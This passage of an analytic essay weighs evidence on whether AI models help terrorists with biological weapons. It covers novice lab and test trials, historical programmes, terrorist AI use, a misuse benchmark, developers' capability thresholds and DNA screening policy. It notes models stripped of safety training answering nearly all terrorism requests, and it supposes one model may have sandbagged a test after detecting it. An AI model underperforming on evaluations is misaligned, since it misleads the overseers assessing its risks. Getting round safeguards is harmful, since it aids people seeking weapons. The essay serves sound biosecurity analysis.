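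Anthropic designed these trials, chose what to publish and has a commercial interest in the results. The Claude 4 result at least went against that interest, because it led to extra restrictions on a product the company wanted to sell. The small samples are a bigger problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, so one or two unusually able people could move the average. A good plan also still has to be carried out, as al-Zawahiri found with Abdur Rauf's sketches of a laboratory.

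### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) call it the largest and longest trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

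The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks, and together they imitated the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that researchers use in gene therapy.

Participants had 39 sessions of four hours, a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they wanted. They received safety training but no protocols, no instruction in how to use the equipment and nobody to ask. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The organisers blocked email and messaging to stop them getting help from friends.

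The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two released during the trial. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

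AI looked more useful on individual tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five, although none of the differences on the four main tasks was statistically significant. The widest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and that difference was significant. But excluding people who dropped out partly undoes the random assignment, because those who stay in one group may differ from those who stay in the other. People with AI also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

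Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. At 21 of these, all except the final step of molecular cloning, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. This is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to show up again at later steps. Still, the pattern fits with the cell culture result. AI seems to have helped people start tasks and get further through them, but not finish them.

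### What nine successes can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence. If two more in the AI group had done so, that group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8 percent. Hong and colleagues estimate that the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them.

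The researchers chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but far fewer did. At the success rate they saw without AI, they calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims some confidence that there was no large effect, which is fair if "large" means at least a tripling of the odds.

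Outside forecasters also overestimated the novices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* covers a companion study in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) predicted the trial's results. According to Hong and colleagues, they forecast that 12 percent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The second figure was clearly too high, since it implied about 21 successes in the AI group, which had four. But the two forecasts together implied that novices with AI would be 2.25 times as likely to succeed, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against the forecasts of how many novices would succeed than against the forecast of how much AI would help.

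To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so that results from a task with many successes, such as cell culture, can help estimate the effect on tasks with few. The model also allows for some participants being more skilled than others. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 percent, which leaves about one chance in seven that it makes no difference or reduces the chance of success.

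The estimate of 1.4 is probably the best single number from the trial, but the researchers chose this analysis only after the trial, because the planned one had so few successes to work with. The estimate also depends on the tasks being alike, which is doubtful because the AI group did better on cell culture but worse on cloning.

People can also easily misread that figure as applying to the whole sequence. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If that is right, AI would raise a 6.6 percent chance of success to about 8.7 percent, or to about 15.5 percent at the top of the interval, so most novices would fail in either case.

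The trial covered only part of the production stage of an attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the novices did not have to acquire them, which is the stage where both Aum's anthrax work and Rauf's stopped. They also did not have to hide their work or prepare and deliver an agent. Hong and colleagues tested the tasks separately and simplified some of them, and they warn against concluding that participants could have carried out a whole project.

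Other conditions were harder than a real group would face. The sessions totalled 156 hours and participants could not study the subject at home, whereas Aum's members worked on biological weapons on and off for years. Each participant also had to do everything alone, while a real group can divide the work or recruit someone who already knows how to do part of it. The completion rates are a poor guide to what a terrorist cell could do, because it is hard to say whether the easier or the harder conditions matter more. The comparison between the study's two groups is more useful, because both worked under the same rules.

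Researchers expected cell culture to be hard for beginners, since people normally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group managed it without one. This suggests that some skills thought to be tacit are easier to learn from the internet than people assumed. It doesn't refute Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's findings about large weapons programmes, which had to combine many such skills.

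### Test questions instead of test tubes

Zhang and colleagues published a much more striking result than Hong and colleagues, also in February 2026. Most of Zhang's team work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, or SecureBio, a non-profit that writes biology tests for AI models. The participants worked only at a computer, on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

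That figure compares odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose between three and four times, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The scores were low partly because several of the tests gave credit only if a person picked out every correct statement from a list.

Novices with AI outscored experts who had used the internet without AI on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. This result got a lot of attention, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The experts might have done better with more time.

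The study also had few participants for its eight sets of problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered the questions in six of the sets, switching between AI and the internet alone from one task to the next. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the two sets that required coding, and most of them did only one task each. Having the same ten people work both ways sensibly cancels out differences in ability. But many answers from ten people are weaker evidence about novices in general than the same number of answers from a few hundred.

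Some participants had experience in testing AI models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at using AI than an ordinary beginner. A few also found questions from two of the tests online, so the researchers ended one of those tests early and asked people not to look at the answers to the other. They could not rule out that people in the internet-only condition used AI elsewhere, though such cheating would have made the effect look smaller. None of these problems seems big enough to explain away a fourfold difference, but the exact size of the effect is doubtful, and so is how far it extends beyond tests.

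### Why the two results differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory | Computer |
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Measure of success | Completing three core tasks | Answering correctly |
| Without AI | 6.6 percent | About 5 percent |
| With AI | 5.2 percent | Over 17 percent |

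The two studies took place at about the same time, with many of the same models, so better AI does not explain the gap. Part of it could be chance, because the laboratory trial had limited statistical power. But most of it probably comes from the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work.

Experts write test questions in the right technical terms, include the relevant facts and make sure that each question has an answer. In a laboratory, by contrast, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details are relevant and put them into words before an AI model can help. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often cannot do this, and that they also cannot tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete. A beginner may therefore spend a week on a bad suggestion that an expert could reject.

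Some of the work is also hard to describe in text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Videos let novices watch somebody's hands, which partly substitutes for standing next to them. As the weeks passed, the participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped.

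Users in both studies seem to have got less help from the models than they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, so some participants would have done better by copying out the AI's answer. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one test of virology troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI 28 percent and the latest models alone between 55 and 61 percent. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because the novices used older models.

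In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to show a model what has gone wrong. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published the reflections of a researcher who helped run the trial. He points out that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and that it can take outside developers months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Either would mean the trial underestimated how much AI can help a more practised user.

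But the same trial offers some evidence against this explanation. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and neither were people who uploaded more pictures. If participants had struggled mainly because they asked too little, the heavy users should have succeeded more often. But heavy users may have asked more because they were stuck, which would hide a real benefit. They may also have asked poor questions, or the AI may have given poor answers.

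### Wrong advice

Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues had noticed this problem in the cloning task, where people with AI asked for their first materials sooner than people without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They went back to the participants' conversations with the models and to their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the planning part of the cloning task. AI should have been most likely to help there, because a person can do the planning entirely on a computer.

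Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for the task, and 12 of them succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 33 people got the first planning decision right in their last attempt, and only 29 also got the second one right. The others started the lab work with a plan that could not have worked, however skilful they were. The original analysis had counted nearly all 60 as having requested the right materials, which made the planning seem to have gone well and the hands-on work look like the obstacle.

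Of the 29 with a sound plan, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41 percent, which is about twice the 20 percent for all 60. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may explain part of the trial's null result, and that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

This seems right, and it fits the original trial, in which cloning was the only task where the AI group trailed the other group. The 41 percent is an upper estimate, though, because people who planned well were probably more careful or more able in general, and some of those who planned badly would have failed at the bench anyway. Even among the 29, more than half failed with a plan that could have worked, so in this account the hands-on barrier is smaller but still exists. The counts also cover only the people with AI, so they can't show whether AI users planned any worse than people who had to rely on the internet.

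SecureBio helped to run the study that found a fourfold effect, so readers might expect it to favour an explanation that reconciles the two results. But it worked from records that another organisation had collected, and others could check its recount against the notebooks.

If the novices failed because text cannot teach manual skills, a better model would not help much, but if they failed partly because the models misled them, each new model could help more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes that the mid-2025 models had made. The older models also did much worse on badly worded questions, which beginners tend to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

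### Better models, but no newer trial

Nobody has yet shown that the better advice leads to more success in the laboratory. No trial of novices doing experiments with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the expectation of more success depends on tests of the models alone. Those tests already looked alarming in early 2025, before the trial found so little effect. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 was then outscoring 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In the trial, people with access to o3 failed to complete the core sequence at nearly the same rate as people without it.

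Test scores have risen since. SecureBio later found that an unreleased model outscored all the experts on the virology test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes OpenAI's newest flagship as highly capable in biology, but with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct step up. Progress may have slowed, or the tests may have become too easy to measure it, since a test can't show much about further gains once models outscore the experts.

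Other tests from late 2026 were designed to be closer to real laboratory work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but seldom chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This resembles the novices' trouble with AI, except that here the models failed to use their own knowledge.

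The result is tentative. Gamow Labs, the company that built the test, ran each agent once on each task and marked the answers against what the laboratory had decided, although another choice may sometimes have been just as good. The decisions also came from drug discovery and genomics, where the problems are probably harder than those a beginner faces when trying to repeat an established procedure. Still, choosing the next step after a failure is a large part of tacit knowledge, and even strong models seem weak at it.

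OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks built around raw experimental data. OpenAI reasons that everyday work is full of failed experiments and unclear images, which older tests may miss. The criticism is fair, and it comes from a developer whose models do well on the older tests. But OpenAI tested AI agents without people, so a high score would not show whether a novice could use the help.

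Real trials are slow by comparison. The Active Site study took four people more than a year to organise and run, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. It cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of what developers of the leading biology tests have spent. METR's author thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, and he wants one about every six months so that researchers can check the biology tests against them. A second trial of the same design could at least show whether newer models have made a difference since the 2025 baseline.

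Even frequent trials would measure only part of the danger. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that testing the risk from end to end is very hard, so researchers have to rely on snapshots. She considers getting information from a model one small step on a long path. She also says AI might motivate someone to cause harm, which experiments with volunteers in a supervised laboratory are unlikely to detect.

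The use of novices is another limit, because the people who ran the biological work for Aum and al-Qaeda all had some scientific training. Someone like Yazid Sufaat might gain more than a beginner from the same model, because he could ask better questions and catch more of the wrong answers, or he might gain less, because he would already know much of what it told him. Anthropic has reported that biologists with doctorates also produced better plans with AI, though even the best plans were not fully workable. No published trial seems to have tested people with that level of training in a laboratory. METR's author says trials with expert teams will be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

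## Which of these barriers AI could lower

AI could most directly lower the barrier of expertise, but few past efforts failed only for lack of it. The table shows where each barrier mattered, with a rough judgement of what AI could do about it.

| Barrier | Where it mattered | Could AI lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Aum's biological work; al-Qaeda's search for a microbiologist; the Sydney plot | Directly |
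| Materials | Aum's and al-Qaeda's anthrax work; al-Qaeda's search for uranium | Indirectly, through advice |
| Facilities | Al-Qaeda after it lost Afghanistan; the Islamic State after it lost Mosul | Not at all, unless laboratories become automated |
| Secrecy | Aum's isolation from outside experts; the three ricin plots | Indirectly, though AI use can also leave evidence |
| Time | Sufaat's few months in Kandahar; the Islamic State's three years | Indirectly, by speeding up the work |
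| Delivery | Aum's sarin; the Islamic State's mustard; the Cologne plot | Indirectly, through advice |
| Motive | The cancelled New York attack; the Indonesian who refused to help Sufaat | Indirectly, by encouraging someone |

Bruce Ivins is missing because, if the FBI was right, he already had nearly everything he needed and only had to decide to act.

The rating for delivery is the least certain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tests that AI developers use for biological risk. Most measure planning and laboratory knowledge, and there is no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with preparation or delivery. The rating for facilities may not last. Anterola and colleagues expect automated laboratories to turn some physical obstacles into problems of information, which AI can help with.

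### Could AI have replaced al-Qaeda's specialist?

Al-Zawahiri wanted a specialist because he and Atef were learning the subject from books and knew they could not do the work themselves. A chatbot could have answered many of their questions. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has made a similar point about cruder attacks. He said a chatbot could give technical advice in place of "a specialist human contact", Computer Weekly reported, but he thought it an open question how much current systems would help terrorists in practice. His official report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), considers seven kinds of terrorist harm that generative AI might cause.

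Sufaat would probably have gained the most from a present-day AI model, since a good one might have helped him plan his work and interpret his results. But no chatbot could have given him a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Rauf had recognised without help that the culture he found was useless. AI also could not have stopped the invasion of Afghanistan, so al-Qaeda's anthrax programme would probably still have ended in autumn 2001.

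Al-Zawahiri would also still have had to judge whether an AI model's advice was right. He had trouble telling whether his scientists were making progress, and the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial often could not tell when a model was wrong.

AI might have made more difference to his recruitment problem. A commercial model with working safeguards should refuse to help, as the man in Bogor did, and its developer may notice the request. A model without safeguards would help anyone who asked, including a group like al-Qaeda that had failed to recruit people because of their scruples.

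Richard Danzig's distinction between a trained chemist, who can follow a recipe, and a biologist, who needs a hands-on feel, suggests that written advice could have helped the chemical programme more than the anthrax programme. Abu Khabab had also already acquired materials for crude agents, though he would still have needed to make much more and deliver it to many people. Active Site and Zhang and colleagues both ran their novice trials in biology, so the results reveal little about how large the effect on chemistry might be.

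### A model with invented numbers

A simple model makes marginal uplift, the part of the danger that is due to AI alone, easier to see. Leaving the scale of an attack aside, the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage:

P(success) = P(acquisition) × P(production) × P(preparation) × P(delivery)

Suppose a small group's chances of success at the four stages are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 (invented numbers). Its chance of completing all four is 0.0036, or about one in 280.

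If AI multiplies the chances of production and preparation by 1.4, each rises from 0.3 to 0.42. The overall chance of success becomes 0.2 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.2, or about 0.71 percent, a marginal uplift of 0.35 percentage points. The group's chance of success has nearly doubled, but it still fails more than 99 times in 100, so accurate reports of the same result could sound either alarming or reassuring.

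If any stage is impossible, the overall chance of success stays at zero, however much AI improves the other stages. A group that cannot get a dangerous organism gains nothing from better advice on growing one. On Leitenberg's reading of the evidence, al-Qaeda was in that position in 2001.

In this model, AI's effect also depends on which stage it improves. A 0.9 chance of success at one stage can rise by only a ninth before it reaches certainty, while a 0.05 chance could in principle rise twentyfold. Anterola and colleagues find that AI models already score close to the maximum on tests of planning for biological attacks, so better models can add little there. Any large gains would have to come at the stages that depend on materials, practised skill and physical work. Anterola and colleagues consider those barriers real for now but already eroding, and warn against treating them as permanent.

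### What the simple product leaves out

A team that is good at one stage tends to be good at the others. Anterola and colleagues therefore define each probability as the chance that a particular kind of attacker completes a stage after completing all the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities is then exact, but they are even harder to estimate.

A group may also have more than one way through a stage, in which case an estimate that considers only one is too low. If the invented group had a second, independent way to acquire its materials, with a 0.1 chance of working, its chance at that stage would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 0.28. Its overall chance without AI would rise from 0.36 to 0.50 percent.

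A group that fails can try again. Ten independent attempts, each with a 0.36 percent chance of success, give about a 3.5 percent chance of at least one success. At 0.71 percent each, the chance is about 6.8 percent. Few groups would get ten attempts, since each one costs money and may attract the police. But the attempts would not be independent, because people learn from failure. Aum failed repeatedly before it killed anyone with sarin.

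AI could also change how many people try. Suppose ten groups make one attempt each without AI, and thirty do so once AI makes the task look feasible. If AI also doubles each group's chance of success, the expected number of successes rises from 0.036 to about 0.21, nearly six times as many. Experiments with volunteers can't measure the increase in attempts, which might matter more than the help AI gives each group. The extra attempts could also add no successes if the newcomers are less competent or easier to catch.

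The figure of 1.4 matches Active Site's estimate for a typical laboratory task, but that estimate is a ratio from a trial, not the probability of completing a stage, and it was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. The fourfold improvement that Zhang and colleagues found is even less suitable because it was in answering test questions.

Nobody has good numbers to replace the invented ones. Anterola and colleagues wanted to calculate the expected harm from biological misuse but decided that the evidence was too thin. Experts can give careful guesses for each stage, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check those guesses against.

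### How much protection inexperience gives

Most people who doubt that AI can help terrorists with biology argue that the work requires tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which SecureBio published in October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others dispute that argument. They object that the term covers everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that no one has seen before. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years of practice. Grouping these skills together makes them all look as hard to learn as the hardest.

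They add that basic skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year, including some in high school, enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. If the simplest kind of misuse needs only basic skills, as Jia and colleagues say, then inexperience stops fewer people every year.

Active Site's trial supports part of this, since most of the novices without AI managed cell culture. But very few of them completed all three core tasks, so learning one technique is much easier than carrying out a sequence of them.

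The claim about the simplest kind of misuse is much harder to assess. Responsible biologists will not describe such a path in public, so outsiders have to take their word for it. Nobody is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack by following one. Seiichi Endo and Yazid Sufaat both had more than basic training, but neither produced a working biological weapon. Both men probably never had the right organism to work with, so their failures do not prove that laboratory skill was the obstacle. The two best-known terrorist programmes are therefore weaker evidence for the tacit-knowledge barrier than its defenders tend to assume.

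Jia and colleagues left the effect of AI for a later article, but if people can easily learn the basic skills without AI, as they argue, then AI adds little to those skills. It should help most with documented skills that many people fail to learn alone. Recognising common mistakes seems the best candidate, because Jia and colleagues say that documented remedies exist for them. AI models have improved at this kind of troubleshooting, at least on tests.

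They also treat communal knowledge, which belongs to groups used to working together, as a separate category. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found something similar in the American and Soviet programmes. Such knowledge matters less to someone attempting something simple alone, and a chatbot seems a poor substitute for it in a large project.

### The case for changing one's mind

Peter Bergen's view is useful because he was sceptical about terrorists' weapons programmes for so long. By September 2026 he thought that terrorists would probably become able to create pathogens in a way that earlier militants could not.

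One of his reasons is that terrorists are often well educated, frequently in engineering. That was equally true when they were failing, so it can't explain why they would succeed now, unless AI helps educated people more than others. He also finds it significant that the warnings come from the leaders of AI companies, whereas before the Iraq war they came from politicians. These leaders know their products better than anyone, but they also have an interest in people believing that the products are powerful and, to a lesser extent, dangerous.

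Bergen also points to biological design. In August 2026 a team at Stanford University reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes this as the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature. The team used a specialised model, and the viruses infect bacteria. Bettelheim and Owens also describe a warning from researchers at six universities, including Johns Hopkins and Oxford, that biological models can help design viral genomes and forecast how pathogens evolve. The researchers said developers often release such models without basic safety assessments.

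Chatbots mostly make information easier to get, while specialised design models can be used to change the agent itself, which could eventually make the worst attack much worse. But a design is useful only to someone who can build it. Aum and al-Qaeda failed with agents that scientists had studied for decades, and they could not have made a better-designed one either. Specialised models therefore seem more important for states and skilled insiders than for the kind of group that has tried so far.

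Expert opinion has moved towards Bergen's view. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over a hundred national security specialists, and Bettelheim and Owens report that 70 percent of them thought AI already adds meaningfully to the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two or three years. The respondents worried most about less-skilled attackers and about agents that could cause pandemics. Experts in similar surveys also predicted attacks in the 2000s that never came, so the result is better evidence that experts are worried than that the danger is real.

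### The case that terrorists will stick to simpler tools

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who study security at Coventry University, doubt that generative AI will transform terrorism. They argue that terrorists choose technology that is accessible, cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that they rarely experiment at the frontier of knowledge. AI can make propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but they found little evidence that terrorists could turn a chatbot's answers into a new kind of weapon. They expect CBR weapons to keep requiring a great deal of skill.

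CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* gives a good reason for this conservatism. A failed operation can expose a network, cost it a safe haven or bring retaliation, so groups prefer methods they know will work. The article adds that terrorists can use existing technology creatively, as the September 11 hijackers did with airliners.

Adam Hadley, who runs the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of this reasoning. But he argues that, by the sceptics' own criteria, terrorists should find an AI model they can download and run privately very attractive. Such a model is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and its developer cannot see who is using it or withdraw it later.

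Hadley is discussing whether terrorists would adopt AI, while the sceptics are mostly discussing whether they would adopt CBR weapons, so they can all be right. A cell might readily use AI to plan a bombing. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed rejected Padilla's radiological plan as too complicated, and a chatbot might well have recommended attacking apartment buildings instead. But if AI made a CBR weapon look as dependable as a bomb, terrorists' preference for reliability would no longer deter them from using it. No such weapon exists yet, and advice alone would not create one, since a group would still have to test the weapon to trust it.

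### What terrorists are known to do with AI

Broekaert and Clarke followed Islamic State's online networks for *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* and found that supporters began experimenting with generative AI around 2023, mostly to make propaganda images. Supporters later used it for translation and for fake news bulletins claiming attacks. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared using AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The magazine's practical advice was unimpressive and included asking a chatbot for ideas for a halal business, such as modest fashion.

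Some supporters have discussed using AI for attacks. Broekaert and Clarke saw users of one of the group's servers seeking guidance on explosives and on code for cyberattacks, but could not establish whether any of them had obtained anything that worked. In April 2025 Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old in Vienna suspected of planning attacks on the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Investigators found no imminent plot, but they did find ChatGPT logs containing violent fantasies and questions about explosives, so a plotter who confides in a chatbot can leave police a record that reading a book would not.

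*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) likewise describes fairly slow adoption, with groups mainly trying to improve what they already did. More recent evidence is more worrying. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, spoke to 27 people who had left Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria. They had used AI in designing explosives and planning attacks, and the Islamic State had sent people to teach the group's militants how to use it. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI provided operational help, which together caused more than 70 deaths.

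Neither the AI use that Juelich documented nor the plots and discussions that Broekaert and Clarke describe involved CBR weapons, but investigators do not publish everything they find, so such cases may exist. Broekaert and Clarke also warn that terrorists often use a new technology badly before they use it well. Islamic State supporters were experimenting with AI long before the group's magazine endorsed it, and the group's use of drones likewise grew rapidly after a period of trial and error. The public evidence so far fits the sceptics' view that terrorists use AI for the kinds of attack they already prefer.

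### How much AI models will tell a terrorist

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot benchmark that tests how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of which anyone can download. About a third of the responses gave help that went beyond an ordinary search.

Other writers have made that figure sound more relevant to CBR weapons than it is. The pilot covered 26 kinds of terrorist misuse from a list of 152, including evading surveillance and planning operations, but Bergen describes it as a set of questions about weapons of mass destruction. The figure of one third is also a share of responses, and does not mean that a third of the models would help someone build such a weapon.

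Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the team could find in public sources. Nine of them gave answers that were technically accurate and could be acted on. But the one example Hadley describes is about explosives, and he gives no separate figure for CBR weapons. The pilot therefore can't show how many of the models would have helped with a CBR weapon, or whether the help would have been any good.

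The pilot does show that safeguards vary widely. Anthropic's Claude was among the safest models tested, but so was Falcon3, a downloadable model from Abu Dhabi, so being downloadable did not by itself determine how safe a model was. Two models from which third parties had removed the safety training answered 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Hadley's organisation hopes to develop the benchmark further and has an interest in showing a need for it, though that would not explain such high figures.

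### How developers judge their own models

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer must apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could help stronger attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. OpenAI's "High" level is close to CB-1 and covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats.

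Anthropic has treated its leading models as past CB-1 since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to Anterola and colleagues. In April 2026 it judged that neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor Claude Mythos Preview had reached CB-2. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in 2025 and GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026. Google DeepMind, which has a single threshold of this kind, decided in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

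A company has good reason to act on a danger it can't rule out, but these decisions don't show that the danger exists. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help novices in this way, and Anthropic described its decision on CB-1 as precautionary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

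OpenAI also compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so a model could count as High even if a free competitor already gave the same help. The comparison is reasonable for a company that wants a fixed reference point, but it does not measure marginal uplift, which depends on what else a person could use today.

In the report it published with Opus 4.7, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident about whether a model passes CB-1. It also conceded that, read literally, the CB-2 wording would fit many existing models, because they already give significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic said this reading did not match the risks it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. It may be right, but a company that writes a threshold, tests its own model and then decides what the threshold meant has a lot of room to reach a convenient answer.

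The measurements behind the decisions are also weak. In Anthropic's trials with experts, AI help multiplied scores for written protocols by 1.82 with Opus 4 and by 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just short of the factor of two the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so Anterola and colleagues warn that both the rise and the fall could be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

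Real misuse would be better evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted five possible attempts between December and August to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses, which means enhancing a pathogen to study it. Bettelheim and Owens quote Anthropic as saying the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats". The company linked them to significant research efforts, with both peaceful and harmful uses, by people associated with hostile states who routinely get round its access controls.

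None of the five cases is publicly known to have involved a terrorist group. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to determine, so some of the users may have been doing legitimate science. The cases do show that skilled people find the models useful enough to seek out despite the restrictions, and that novices are only part of the problem. Anthropic restricts its newest models on biological questions that people could misuse, and it wants more checks on who its users are and where they work.

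### Why materials matter more if knowledge is cheap

In the invented example, AI raised a group's chance of success from 0.36 to 0.71 percent. If the authorities then controlled materials more strictly and halved the chance of acquiring them from 0.2 to 0.1, the group's chance of success would fall to 0.35 percent, cancelling the whole effect of AI. Before AI, the same measure would have reduced the chance of success by only 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.35 afterwards. Controls on materials therefore reduce the chance of success by more when the other stages are easier.

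For biological weapons, much of the debate is about synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers or make on their own machines. A laboratory could in principle use it to build a dangerous organism that it could not obtain any other way, which is the stage where Aum and al-Qaeda failed. To reduce this risk, suppliers can screen both the order and the customer before they supply the DNA.

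On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen orders, verify their customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

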